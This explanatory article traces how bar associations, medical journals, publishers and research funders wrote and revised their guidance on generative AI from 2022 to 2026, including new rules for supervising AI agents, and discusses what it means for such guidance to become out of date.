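# How quickly professional guidance on generative AI has gone out of date

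## What is professional guidance on generative AI, and when is it out of date?

Professional guidance on generative AI is the advice or rules that a body with authority over a profession's conduct gives its members on using tools such as ChatGPT. Bar associations write it for lawyers, medical boards for doctors, and committees of journal editors for the scientists who publish with them. The first guidance came out within a few months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and many of these bodies have since replaced theirs. How quickly guidance ages depends partly on what "out of date" means, and people use the phrase in several senses.

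Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or computer code from patterns it has learned in existing material. The kind that matters most to the professions is the large language model (LLM), which developers train on very large amounts of text until it can continue almost any passage, a word or part of a word at a time. ChatGPT began as a chat interface to such a model. *Considerations when using ChatGPT and generative artificial intelligence software* (2024), the Bar Council's guidance for barristers in England and Wales, compares this process to predictive text on a phone. The comparison is fair about the basic mechanism and helps to explain the best-known failure, since a program that picks likely words can produce a plausible but nonexistent court case. False or invented output presented as fact is usually called a hallucination.

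Older machine-learning tools did not fail in this way. *Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms* (Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues, 2026) explains that law and accounting firms used these tools to extract information from existing records, such as the clauses of one type in a pile of contracts. Such a tool could miss a clause but could not make one up. Generative tools write the kind of document a professional would write for a client. They also take instructions in ordinary language, so the client can use them too.

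A chatbot answers a prompt, and a person then decides what to do with the answer. An agentic system, or AI agent, works towards a goal over many steps with little human prompting, using other software such as a web browser, a file store or an email account. It can therefore act on its output without anyone reading it first. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives legal examples, including revising pleadings over several rounds and handling the intake of new clients.

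### What changed between 2022 and 2026

| Date | Change | What it meant for users |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | People type or paste text into a chat window; the model has nothing newer than its training data |
| February 2023 to October 2024 | Microsoft adds a chat model to its Bing search engine; OpenAI later adds search to ChatGPT | Answers draw on current web pages and carry links, which may or may not support them |
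| November 2023 | Microsoft starts selling Copilot, an assistant inside Word, Outlook and Excel, to large firms | Generative AI turns up in software that people already had open |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1, a "reasoning" model | The model works through intermediate steps before it answers, and does much better at mathematics and code |
| 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Code and OpenAI releases ChatGPT agent | The software edits files, runs programs and operates websites |
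| Late 2026 | Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more | A user may see only the finished work |

It is easy to underestimate how quickly the last two rows are changing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, estimate that agents could reliably complete software tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

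The addition of AI to office software got less attention, but it created a different problem for rule-writers. A rule about "using ChatGPT" is written for people who choose to open ChatGPT. The State Bar of California now warns that legal research platforms, document review systems and practice management tools often contain AI even when they aren't labeled as such. A lawyer who has never used a chatbot may therefore be using generative AI every day.

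### Who issues guidance, and with what force

Almost every organisation that can tell professionals what to do has issued guidance on generative AI, including bar associations, courts, medical boards, journal editors, news organisations, education ministries and exam boards. The documents take many forms. Durham University's *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) lists what British professional and accrediting bodies have published, including guidance for barristers and solicitors, a position paper for accountants, a policy on assessments, a statement by archaeologists and a blog post by the British Psychological Society. The compilers found nothing for six subjects, among them geography, sociology and theology.

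The consequences of ignoring a text vary at least as much. Barristers in England and Wales have two texts on AI. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, states that its note is not "guidance" in the sense of the regulator's handbook, though the note reflects "current professional expectations". The regulator, the Bar Standards Board, ties the expectations in its *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technologies* (2026) to Core Duties and numbered rules that already bind every barrister. It mostly uses "must" for those duties and "should" for good practice.

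Lawyers can face discipline even without rules specific to AI. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, a 2025 High Court case, counsel had filed pleadings with five fabricated citations, though the lawyers denied using AI. The judge made costs orders against counsel and the instructing solicitors and referred them to their regulators. The duties they had breached, such as the duty not to mislead a court, are much older than ChatGPT. The Bar Standards Board (2026) gave this judgment as one of its reasons when it announced its AI guidance. An advisory note can therefore describe a fully enforceable duty, and a lawyer who treats the note as optional may face a costs order or referral to a regulator.

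Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association issued in July 2024, is also not binding on American lawyers, according to Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework*. California's bar described its own guidance as "guiding principles" and expressly not "best practices", in a passage that Internet for Lawyers quotes. In August 2025, however, the California Supreme Court (2025) directed the State Bar to consider moving those principles into the comments on the state's Rules of Professional Conduct. The bar's ethics committee responded with *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (State Bar of California).

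News organisations mostly write rules for their own staff, and enforce them as employers. Journalists and editors in Dutch newsrooms, interviewed for *On Controlled Change* (2025), thought adaptability crucial because the tools were changing so fast, and one described an internal "living document" that sets out what counts as responsible use. Guidance counts as living here if its issuer promises to keep it under review. The British Educational Research Association, for example, promises to review its AI statement every year. The American Bar Association's committee made no such promise, but it expected that it would need to update Opinion 512 as the tools developed, according to 2Civility's *Breaking Down the ABA's Guidance on Using Generative AI in Legal Practice* (2024).

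### The recurring kinds of clause

Whatever the profession, the same few kinds of clause keep coming up:

- A ban forbids a use outright: California lawyers must not let an AI system file court documents by itself.
- A disclosure rule makes people declare AI use to an editor, court, client, patient, reader or teacher: barristers must be open about it when a client or court asks.
- A verification duty makes a human professional check the output before relying on it: lawyers must confirm that a cited case exists and supports the point.
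- A confidentiality rule limits what people may put into the system: the Bar Council tells barristers never to enter personal data in a prompt.
- A capability claim is a statement of what AI can or cannot do: the Bar Council describes general-purpose LLMs as unreliable for "source-based" research.
- A named product ties the text to something on sale at the time: the same note gives GPT-5 as the latest version of ChatGPT.

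### Three ways of being out of date

The simplest way for guidance to go out of date is for its issuer to replace it, which usually leaves a record. The State Bar of California states on the first page of its 2026 guidance that the document replaces its *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Other issuers' revisions are harder to trace. The Bar Council revised its note in November 2025 but kept the original issue date, 30 January 2024, at the top, with the new date on a line marked "last reviewed". Durham University's list, updated the following month, still dates the note January 2024.

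Guidance can also be wrong about the technology, whether or not anybody has replaced it. Legal scholars were studying this problem before generative AI. Bennett Moses (2007) argues in *Recurring Dilemmas* that a rule becomes obsolete when the premise that justified it no longer holds. One example is a California law of 1872 that conclusively presumed a husband to be the father of his wife's child if the couple lived together and he was not impotent. The law made sense when paternity was hard to establish, but much less sense once there were DNA tests. Salvador (2026) reviewed 62 works on the subject in *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change* and reached a similar definition. A rule becomes obsolete when a change in circumstances makes its underlying assumptions incorrect and also leaves it less likely to do more good than harm. On that definition, a false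 sentence makes a guidance document obsolete only if the document's advice depends on it.

The age of guidance is weak evidence that it is out of date. Bennett Moses (2003) pointed out in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that most new technology does not require the law to change. For example, killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. Similarly, barristers are personally responsible for work done in their name whether or not they use generative AI.

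Finally, practitioners may have stopped following the text, which Salvador also counts as a form of obsolescence and calls a loss of efficacy. But a rule that nobody obeys may still be in force. A London court convicted the editor and the publisher of the newspaper *Gay News* of blasphemous libel in 1977, more than fifty years after the previous conviction for that offence. Similarly, a professional body that leaves an ignored AI rule on its website could still enforce it.

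These conditions do not always occur together, as the Bar Council's revision shows. The Bar Council said it had added the names of newer products, including Gemini, Perplexity, Harvey and Microsoft Copilot, along with recent cases and an academic study. Hogan Lovells' *Bar Council's updated AI guidance* describes the revision as an evolution of the 2024 text with limited change in practice. So the earlier version was superseded although most of its advice still stood. The new version had weak points from the day it appeared. It says that LLM software "does not analyse the content of data", while Bengio and colleagues, writing at about the same time, counted data analysis among the things that AI systems already did for scientists. The Bar Council's sentence will mislead a barrister who wants to know whether a tool can find the inconsistencies in a set of accounts, though it could be defended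 as a point about mechanism, since predicting words is not analysis in the way a human does it. The note's error rate for specialist legal research tools, between 17% and 33% of queries, comes from a Stanford study of May 2024, which was already eighteen months old. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.

Even careful experts' guidance goes out of date. Bengio and colleagues also listed things that most experts agreed AI could not do, including solving mathematics problems that require novel insight. Eight months later, Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) described OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science. A leading specialist said the proof rested on a completely new construction.

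In the opposite case, the issuer leaves a text unchanged while circumstances change. California's 2023 guidance stayed in force until May 2026, by which time agents had been on sale for more than a year. Its failure to cover agents was only a gap, which Bennett Moses distinguishes from obsolescence. But its requirement that lawyers review all AI-generated work assumed that a lawyer would see the work before it reached a court or a client, and an agent with access to a filing system can break that assumption. The duty remained sound, but the arrangement that had made it easy to perform was gone. The State Bar's 2026 version addressed this by requiring a lawyer's review and approval before any document goes to a court.

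The amount of rewording is a poor guide to how much a revision matters. In 2023 the State Bar wrote that a lawyer "should understand" the risks and benefits of generative AI. In 2026 it changed "should" to "must", so what had read as a recommendation now reads as a requirement. By contrast, a revision can add a long list of product names without changing what anyone has to do.

Abandonment in practice is the hardest of these conditions to establish, because it does not show up in the documents. If an institution wrote "declare any use of AI" with chatbots in mind, the rule now also covers grammar checkers and the summaries at the top of web searches, and people may well stop declaring. Differences between the guidance of neighbouring bodies can hint that expectations are shifting. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, as summarised in 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief*, does not recommend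 AI for legal research to find new, unverified information. Some months later, the Bar Standards Board rated legal research by barristers as a medium risk to manage. But judges and barristers do different jobs, so the contrast is weak evidence at best. Establishing whether people still follow a rule requires surveys of practitioners or disciplinary records, and for most guidance on AI, both are much scarcer than the guidance itself.

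## How have scientific journals and research funders changed their rules?

Scientific journals wrote some of the earliest rules on generative AI because papers had started naming ChatGPT as an author. *AI in Scholarly Publishing* (Flanagin, 2024), a talk by the executive managing editor of the medical journal JAMA, lists two preprints and two published articles that credited ChatGPT or an earlier GPT model as an author by January 2023. All four gave the program an institutional affiliation, and one gave it an email address.

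On 20 January 2023 the World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) published four recommendations, summarised by Lapeña (2023), a journal editor who helped to write them. The recommendations are that chatbots cannot be authors, authors should be open about using them, authors are responsible for what a chatbot contributes, and editors need tools for detecting AI-generated content. A chatbot cannot take responsibility for a paper, sign a conflict-of-interest statement or hold copyright.

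Publishers agreed almost at once that a chatbot could not be an author, but they disagreed about whether authors could use one. Springer Nature, with nearly 3,000 journals, let authors use ChatGPT in preparing papers, and Elsevier, with about 2,800, had a similar policy, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ChatGPT can’t be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say*. Both wanted authors to disclose that they had used it. Science did not allow authors to use ChatGPT at all.

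### Science bans AI text, then allows it

In a January 2023 editorial, "ChatGPT is fun, but not an author", Science's editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, wrote that papers could not contain text, figures, images or graphics from ChatGPT or any other AI tool. Breaking the rule would be scientific misconduct "no different from altered images or plagiarism of existing works", as quoted by Becker's Hospital Review. Thorp exempted data sets that researchers had deliberately generated with AI as part of a study.

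*Science* justified the ban by saying that it expected original work from authors and that a chatbot's output was not original. This position was unusual even then. Purdy's *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements* compared publishers' policies while the ban was in force, and every other policy in the comparison allowed some AI-generated material.

Science reversed the ban on 16 November 2023, allowing authors to use AI in their research and in writing it up if they noted this in the cover letter and the acknowledgments. They also had to disclose the full prompt and the tool's version, according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023). Editors could reject a paper if its authors had used AI inappropriately.

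Thorp and the executive editor, Valda Vinson, explained the change in a commentary. They had started with a "very restrictive stance" to see which uses scientists would come to accept. Since then, editors' organisations including WAME and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) had changed their policies. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in the meantime, but the editors presented the new policy as a response to opinion in the profession.

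ChatGPT still could not be an author, despite what the headline in Times Higher Education suggested. Authors still needed an editor's permission to use AI-generated images, and reviewers still could not use AI because it might breach the manuscript's confidentiality. Science warned that its position on images might change with copyright law and industry standards. In slides for a National Academies event, it also promised to "cautiously adapt as needed".

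*Science* has since changed its rules again. Manusights' *Science (AAAS) AI Policy*, a guide by a company that sells manuscript checks, says the rules now depend on how authors use AI. Authors can use it to polish their language, search the literature and gather references without declaring it. They must declare AI drafting and translation in the acknowledgments, and they must describe AI data analysis, or AI code that changes what a program does, in the methods section. They still cannot use AI illustrations unless an editor agrees. The current guidelines do not repeat the 2023 warning about misconduct.

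Science's general editorial policies still ask authors to note AI used "as aids in the writing or presentation of the manuscript", while the newer guidelines exempt language polishing. An author who used a chatbot to fix the English in a finished paper could therefore reach different conclusions from the two texts about whether to disclose it. The exemption is probably the one to follow because it is more specific.

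Some guidance from other institutions also still includes the ban that Science has repealed. Kennesaw State University's *AI Disclosure Requirements in Research and Publishing* says that Science completely bans AI-generated text, then adds that authors must disclose their full prompts. This combines the journal's January 2023 ban with the November 2023 rule that replaced it. A researcher who relied on the page would avoid a use that Science allows.

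### ICMJE moves towards penalties

The ICMJE is a small working group of medical editors, and many journals outside the group follow its recommendations. It acknowledges in its *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025) that it "has no authority to monitor or enforce" that wider use. It publishes an annotated copy with each update, which makes the history of the recommendations unusually easy to follow.

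| Edition | What changed on AI |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | A new section tells journals to require disclosure from authors and rules out AI authors. Reviewers should disclose their own use. |
| January 2024 | Authors report writing help in the acknowledgments and research uses in the methods section. Reviewers must get permission first. Editors receive a warning about confidentiality. |
| January 2025 | The list of changes has no AI item, but it includes authors' responsibility for accurate references. |
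| January 2026 | A new Section V covers authors, reviewers and editors. Undisclosed use may count as misconduct. |

*ICMJE Recommendations Update (May 2023)*, from the European Medical Writers Association (EMWA, 2023), lists the sections that changed in the first of these editions. The committee's own lists cover the rest (ICMJE, 2024, 2025, 2026).

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) changed its rule for peer reviewers each time it revised its AI guidance. In May 2023 it asked reviewers to disclose whether and how they had used AI, and warned that confidentiality might prevent them from uploading a manuscript to an AI tool (Saver, *2023 update to ICMJE recommendations*, 2023). From January 2024 reviewers had to ask the journal's permission before using AI (The Publication Plan, *ICMJE recommendations update 2024*, 2024). By April 2025 the reviewers' section no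 longer told them to disclose AI use.

The 2026 edition brought back disclosure and relaxed the permission rule. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers* requires reviewers to either follow the journal's stated policy or ask permission. The permission rule probably changed because more journals now have policies, which makes asking each time a nuisance.

Journal editors now face a stricter rule on AI. In 2024 and 2025 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) told them only to "be aware" that processing manuscripts with AI could violate confidentiality. Under its *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, neither editors nor reviewers should upload a manuscript to a system that cannot assure confidentiality unless the authors explicitly agree. Journals that use AI for copy-editing should also tell authors.

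The most consequential new sentence is in ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, which warns that not disclosing AI use "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances". The April 2025 definition of misconduct covered fabricated data, plagiarism and the purposeful hiding of financial interests, but did not mention AI. The ICMJE has added the word "misconduct" to its AI rules, while Science has dropped it from its own. However, Science had threatened authors for using AI, whereas the ICMJE threatens them for hiding it.

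Some of the guidance in the new Section V is older. The bans on AI authorship and on citing AI output as a primary source both date from 2023. According to the annotated copy, ICMJE (2026), the committee repeats some guidance because many readers consult only the section they need. But the section's introduction, ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, describes a change in circumstances, with the spread of large language models having made their use "ubiquitous".

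The January 2025 edition may matter more than it looks. Under the text in force that April, authors are responsible for citing references accurately and should be able to attest that each reference supports the statement it accompanies. Because the rule doesn't mention any tool, it covers references invented by an author, a colleague or a chatbot, and the committee will not need to rewrite it when the tools change.

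### JAMA Network adds bans to its disclosure rules

JAMA Network, which publishes JAMA and specialist medical journals, has issued four policies. Under the January 2023 version, AI tools did not qualify for authorship. Authors who used AI to create content or help with writing had to name the tool, its version and its manufacturer and describe what it had produced. The policy exempted "basic tools for checking grammar, spelling, references, etc." (policy text quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Academic Articles*, 2023).

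The editors extended the guidance to peer reviewers and editors in August 2023, and that month the submission form began to include a question about whether authors had used AI. Authors answered yes on only 1.6% of submissions over the next 13 months, according to Flanagin. In March 2024 the editors asked for more detail, including the dates of use and the parts of the manuscript affected. Authors who used AI in the research itself had to report their prompts, in order and with any revisions, and explain how they had dealt with bias and inaccuracy.

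The basic position was permissive throughout. In a November 2024 post, *Can JAMA Network Authors Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Content?*, Sakhnovsky, a member of the journals' staff, said they could, provided they were transparent. Sakhnovsky also correctly predicted that the guidance would change.

The August 2026 policy still allows AI for many purposes, but it adds a set of bans. The fullest description is RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), whose author acknowledges having used AI to research and organise it. Authors may no longer use AI to:

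- generate or format references
- draft opinion pieces, letters to the editor or online comments
- create or manipulate clinical images, illustrations, video or audio, except as part of disclosed research methods
- help write replies to reviewers and editors

For images, this was a change of degree. The earlier policy "discouraged" AI-made images outside formal research and required authors to describe any they submitted.

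JAMA Network's editors had seen a growing number of manuscripts with plausible references to papers that did not exist, sometimes attributed to real researchers. They had also seen a surge in opinion pieces and letters, often from people with no expertise in the topic. According to NISO's announcement, *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026), the policy explains the reasons for its prohibitions, and authors remain responsible for the accuracy of their content however they produced it.

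The two main bans have different reasons. The ban on AI references responds to errors, so one could argue that it should end if models stop inventing papers. The ban on AI in opinion articles would still apply even if models were perfectly accurate, because the editors want these articles to contain a person's own insight. Checking the output or disclosing the tool would not provide that.

Authors still do not have to declare grammar and spelling checks, an exemption that is one of the oldest parts of the policy. In 2023 they did not have to declare basic tools for checking references either, but in 2026 they may not use AI even to format references. The two rules may be compatible, since the editors recommend ordinary reference managers, but an author who had come to treat an AI formatting tool as a "basic tool" would now be breaking the rules.

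The first policy, in 2023, already had a disclosure rule, and in some respects authors have less freedom in 2026 than they did then. Editage, a company that sells services to authors, describes this period as a progression from simple authorship bans to comprehensive frameworks, which obscures both points.

### Other publishers went the other way

Elsevier also updated its rules in August 2026, relaxing its policy on images. The earlier policy did not let authors create or alter images with generative AI unless this was part of the research. Authors may now use AI to help make explanatory images, such as flow charts, timelines and diagrams of an experiment, according to *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (Zhang, 2026).

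| Use of AI | JAMA Network, August 2026 | Elsevier, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and spelling | Allowed, no declaration | Allowed, no declaration |
| Preparing a research manuscript | Allowed if declared in the acknowledgments | Allowed with a separate AI declaration |
| Charts of results | Allowed if described in the figure legend | Allowed if derived directly from the data and reproducible |
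| Clinical or primary research images | Banned outside disclosed research methods | Authors may not create or alter images of data they did not directly obtain |
| References | Banned | Authors must check for fabricated ones |

Elsevier and JAMA Network have both seen the problem of invented references. Elsevier relies on authors to check for them, while JAMA Network no longer trusts that approach. JAMA's bans are easier to state but may not be easier to enforce, since an editor has no obvious way to tell how an author made a correct, well-formatted reference list.

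Disclosure rules also vary between publishers. Elsevier wants a declaration when a tool makes substantive changes to sentence structure, organisation or content. The ICMJE calls AI spell-checking "generally viewed as acceptable" but still tells authors to disclose if and how they used AI. The American Journal of Political Science introduced its AI policies in 2025 and had already updated them by April 2026. *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors* (Reiter and Berinsky, 2026) requires more, telling authors to disclose "any artificial intelligence tools" used in preparing the manuscript or doing the research.

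### Research funders and one conference

Funders have to regulate both grant applicants and peer reviewers. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, started with the reviewers. In June 2023 it prohibited them from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, because this could disclose a confidential research plan to an outside company.

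The US National Science Foundation adopted a less strict policy that December. It barred reviewers only from using AI tools it had not approved, and it encouraged applicants to indicate any AI use in their project descriptions, according to a summary by Kennesaw State University. The agency can loosen its rule for reviewers by approving a tool, without issuing a new policy.

In July 2025 the NIH extended its AI rules to applicants. From 25 September it would not accept applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' own original ideas, and Nair, writing for the author-services company Enago, warns that such applications may be rejected. The NIH also limited each lead investigator to six applications a year, after finding that one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. Like the JAMA editors' ban on AI-written letters, the NIH rule responds to how easy it has become to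 produce a document that experts must then spend time reading. However, it is hard to tell whether a proposal that a scientist outlines and a model drafts counts as "substantially developed by AI".

The European Commission published its *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research*, which are meant to be revised, in March 2024 and released a second version in April 2025. The guidelines are not binding. In them, the Commission asks researchers to take responsibility for AI output, be open about substantial use, and avoid using generative AI substantially in sensitive work such as peer review.

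The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main venues for publishing machine-learning research, banned text produced by a large language model from papers for its 2023 meeting, unless the text was part of the experiments. After objections, the organisers clarified that authors could still use a model to edit or polish their own writing. At later meetings, authors could use generative AI as long as they took full responsibility for the paper.

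For 2026 the organisers offered two policies on reviewing. Under the conservative one, reviewers could not use language models. Under the permissive one, they could use models to help them understand a paper and polish their reviews, but not to judge the paper. A conference can experiment in this way because its rules expire by default with each year's call for papers, whereas a journal's rules stay in force until somebody changes them.

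### What surveys of publishers found, and when

These changes make surveys of journal policies hard to use without a date. By October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, 87 of the 100 highest-ranked scientific journals had published guidance for authors on generative AI, according to a BMJ study reported by Sakhnovsky. But that count would have included Science's ban, which ended weeks later, and it was made before the ICMJE required reviewers to ask permission and JAMA Network asked for dates and prompts.

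Purdy had the same problem with the finding that Science alone forbade AI text, and had to add that Science now permits it. Such a survey is good evidence of what journals required on the day someone read the policies, but little evidence of what they require now.

Rules for reviewers have remained more varied than rules for authors. At the 2025 meeting of the Council of Science Editors, Flanagin compared the policies of leading journals and publishers. Their policies on reviewers' use of generative AI ranged from a complete ban to a ban only on tools that could not guarantee confidentiality, according to Science Editor (2025).

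Journals now broadly agree on authors' use of AI. MIT Communication Lab (2023), in a guide updated in November 2026, reports that some publishers first banned generative AI and others made authors ask permission case by case, but that most now allow it with disclosure, including Science, JAMA Network, Elsevier and Springer Nature. The summary is accurate but omits JAMA Network's ban on AI-drafted letters, which applies even when authors disclose their use of AI.

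The rule against listing AI as an author has not changed. Manusights checked 49 policies and found none that allows it. WAME kept the rule when it revised its recommendations in May 2023, and every ICMJE edition since then has also kept it. The ICMJE has given the same reason throughout, that a chatbot cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work.

WAME's version also relies on the claim that chatbots "cannot understand the role of authors". Someone could dispute that as models improve, but the rule has a separate legal basis. WAME's *Chatbots, Generative AI, and Scholarly Manuscripts* points out that an author must be a legal person in most jurisdictions, and improving a model would not make it a legal person.

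## How have bar associations changed their rules for lawyers?

Bar associations had more to go on than journal editors, who had to work out from scratch whether a chatbot could be an author. Lawyers already had enforceable rules on competence, confidentiality and honesty towards courts, and the associations' first texts on generative AI mostly explained how a lawyer using a chatbot could comply with them. Some of these explanations are harder to apply to AI agents, and five of the best-known bodies have reacted at quite different speeds.

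| Body | First text on generative AI | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State Bar of California | Practical guidance, 16 November 2023 | Replaced on 14 May 2026; amendments to six conduct rules still in draft |
| Florida Bar | Opinion 24-1, 19 January 2024 | Still in force; a separate opinion on agents is in draft |
| Bar Council of England and Wales | Guidance, 30 January 2024 | Revised in November 2025 |
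| New York State Bar Association | Task force report, 2024 | New guidelines approved on 31 October 2026 |
| American Bar Association | Formal Opinion 512, July 2024 | Apparently unchanged |

### California replaces its guidance

The State Bar of California, which licenses and disciplines the state's lawyers, expected to revise its first guidance on generative AI. In the 2023 staff report that accompanied the guidance, the bar called it "an interim step" and said the existing rules could cover generative AI "at this time". The bar also calls the guidance a "living document", and its *Ethics & Technology Resources* page uses the same description for the current version.

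Even so, the bar revised the guidance only after the state Supreme Court sent it a letter on 22 August 2025, 21 months after the guidance was published. The court singled out lawyers' use of "agentic AI" tools as something the bar should consider. According to *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026), the bar's ethics committee then reconvened a working group on AI, brought in outside specialists and arranged live demonstrations of agents. Mohebbi and Brewer asked the trustees to approve the new text and "depublish" the 2023 version, and attached a marked-up copy that shows every deletion.

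The committee had written the 2023 text for lawyers who type something into a tool and read what comes back. Lawyers could use AI output "as a starting point" if they scrutinised it carefully, and the committee suggested that they supplement AI research with their own. But an agent may act before anyone reads its output. It may also have standing access to a firm's email, client files and calendars, so it can leak confidential information that nobody typed into it.

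The State Bar of California dealt with this in 2026 through several new duties:

- Lawyers must limit what an agent can reach, and must not let it send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review.
- They must not let an agent make substantive legal determinations, give legal advice, or prepare and file pleadings without "meaningful" supervision and review.
- They must not let an AI system communicate with a court, or make representations on their behalf, autonomously.
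- They must reassess a system periodically, because its maker may update or replace the underlying model.

The committee also adopted a sliding scale, which requires more oversight from lawyers when a system has more autonomy. This is probably the most durable idea in the document, since it does not depend on what any particular product can do. How to apply it is less clear, because the committee did not define "meaningful" and made lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving "all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". An agent that coordinates a large document review could make thousands of small decisions, and a lawyer cannot tell from the text whether each one must be reviewed.

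Several other changes gave lawyers more room. In 2023 lawyers had to anonymise client information, and they could not put confidential information into any tool that lacked adequate protections. The 2026 text drops the duty to anonymise and lets lawyers use a tool that carries material risks if the client gives informed consent. The 2023 committee also recommended that firms consult IT professionals about any system that would receive confidential information. Now "reasonable efforts" may include such consultation, depending on the circumstances.

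Other duties became firmer. Under the 2023 guidance, lawyers "should" consider telling clients about their use of AI, and now they "must" consider it. They also "must" follow a client's instructions restricting AI, whereas before they only "should" review them. The committee removed its statement that the guidance contained guiding principles and not best practices. It also stopped listing the technology's "novelty" as a factor in what to tell clients, presumably because it was no longer novel.

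Apart from the passages on agents, the section on billing grew the most. Under the 2023 guidance, lawyers were not to charge hourly fees for time that AI had saved them. The committee replaced this with a similar requirement that hourly bills reflect the time actually spent, and added that lawyers may build the savings into competitive flat fees. Subscriptions to general tools now count as overhead. Lawyers may pass on per-use fees for a particular matter at cost if the fee agreement discloses them, but they need the client's informed written consent to add a markup.

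Finally, the committee expanded its definition of "generative artificial intelligence" to include "any current or future computational system that generates outputs, recommendations, or actions". This should spare the committee from revising the text whenever a new kind of AI product comes out, but read literally, the definition also covers ordinary software such as spreadsheets.

### California's conduct rules are still in draft

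The court had also asked whether the guidance belonged in the comments to the Rules of Professional Conduct. Under California's rule 1.0, these comments help lawyers interpret the rules but are not themselves a basis for discipline. The ethics committee proposed new or amended comments to six rules in March 2026, then rewrote three of them in June after the first round of public comment.

| Rule | Draft of March 2026 | Draft of June 2026 |
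|---|---|---|
| 1.1, competence | Lawyers must independently review and verify any AI output | Lawyers must exercise professional judgment about all aspects of AI use, and must verify the legal authorities they cite |
| 1.4, communication | Lawyers must give clients enough information for informed decisions if AI use poses a significant risk or materially affects the work | Keeping clients informed includes evaluating what to tell them about AI use |
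| 1.6, confidentiality | "Revealing" information includes exposing it to an AI tool if this creates a "material" risk of misuse | The risk must be "substantial"; factors include data retention, model training and security |

The committee did not change the other three, which cover checking authorities before citing them to a court (rule 3.3), firms' internal policies on AI (rule 5.1) and instructing nonlawyer staff (rule 5.3).

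The June drafts require less of lawyers than the March drafts did, especially on competence. The headline of LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) was accurate when the article came out in May, but by 12 June the committee had dropped that requirement from the proposed comment. Under the guidance that the trustees had approved in May, lawyers were still supposed to review, verify and correct AI output. If the June wording had become final, California's non-binding guidance would have been stricter than the official comment on the rule it interprets.

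The second comment period closed on 6 August. In early December, the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page listed another, open until 12 January 2027. The trustees then have to consider the amendments, and the Supreme Court has to adopt them. The comments, as the State Bar described them in June, cover "technology, including artificial intelligence" and do not mention agents, although the court's request included them.

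The legislature has meanwhile passed Senate Bill 574, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in the autumn of 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, eleven days before the bar's comment period ends. According to *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026), the law bars lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI, requires them to take reasonable steps to verify AI output, and prohibits them from filing any court paper containing a citation they have not personally verified. Carolino also reports that the law firm Holland & Knight interprets the last requirement as covering every citation in a filing, including one supplied by a paralegal or copied from an old brief.

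The bill may already have made part of the May guidance out of date. The State Bar lets a lawyer put confidential information into a risky tool with the client's informed consent. Carolino's summary of the bill mentions no such exception, and Holland & Knight thinks the confidentiality duty might rule out some consumer AI tools altogether. A lawyer who follows only the guidance could therefore break the law in January. The bill also directs the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to revisit its AI standard publicly as the technology develops.

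### Florida drafts a second opinion

Florida's first guidance came earlier than most and has lasted longer. In Opinion 24-1, the Florida Bar (2024) allowed lawyers to use generative AI if they protected confidential information, did competent work and billed properly. The opinion is advisory. Lawyers have to review AI work as they would a paralegal's, according to LawNext's *Florida Bar Ethics Opinion OKs Lawyers’ Use of Generative AI* (2024).

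The drafters warned lawyers that an "overly welcoming" chatbot on a firm's website might give legal advice or create a lawyer-client relationship without the lawyer's knowledge. But such a chatbot only answers visitors. The Florida Bar's new draft considers an agent that manages a lawyer's calendar. To do so, the agent reads the lawyer's email, notifies the people invited to meetings, writes the agendas, and records and transcribes the meetings. Each task carries its own risks, and the lawyer may have approved only the general instruction to manage the calendar.

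Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reports the Florida Bar's main proposals. Agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. Clients should know when they are communicating with an AI program, and when an agent is recording their conversations with their lawyer. Lawyers should also warn clients that the clients' own prompts and chat histories with an outside AI provider may not be privileged, so an opponent might be able to obtain them.

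California lets an AI agent do almost any task under a lawyer's meaningful supervision, except deal with courts on its own. Florida would prohibit some tasks however closely a lawyer supervises. Florida's version is easier to follow where it names specific tasks, such as depositions. However, "activities that call for an attorney's own judgment" could cover most of legal practice, and lawyers may disagree about whether that includes drafting a first settlement offer.

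A committee of the Florida Bar's governors votes on the proposal in the week of 7 December 2026. If the committee approves it, the governors would probably take a final vote in the spring. Opinion 24-1 remains in force, and the new opinion appears to supplement it rather than replace it.

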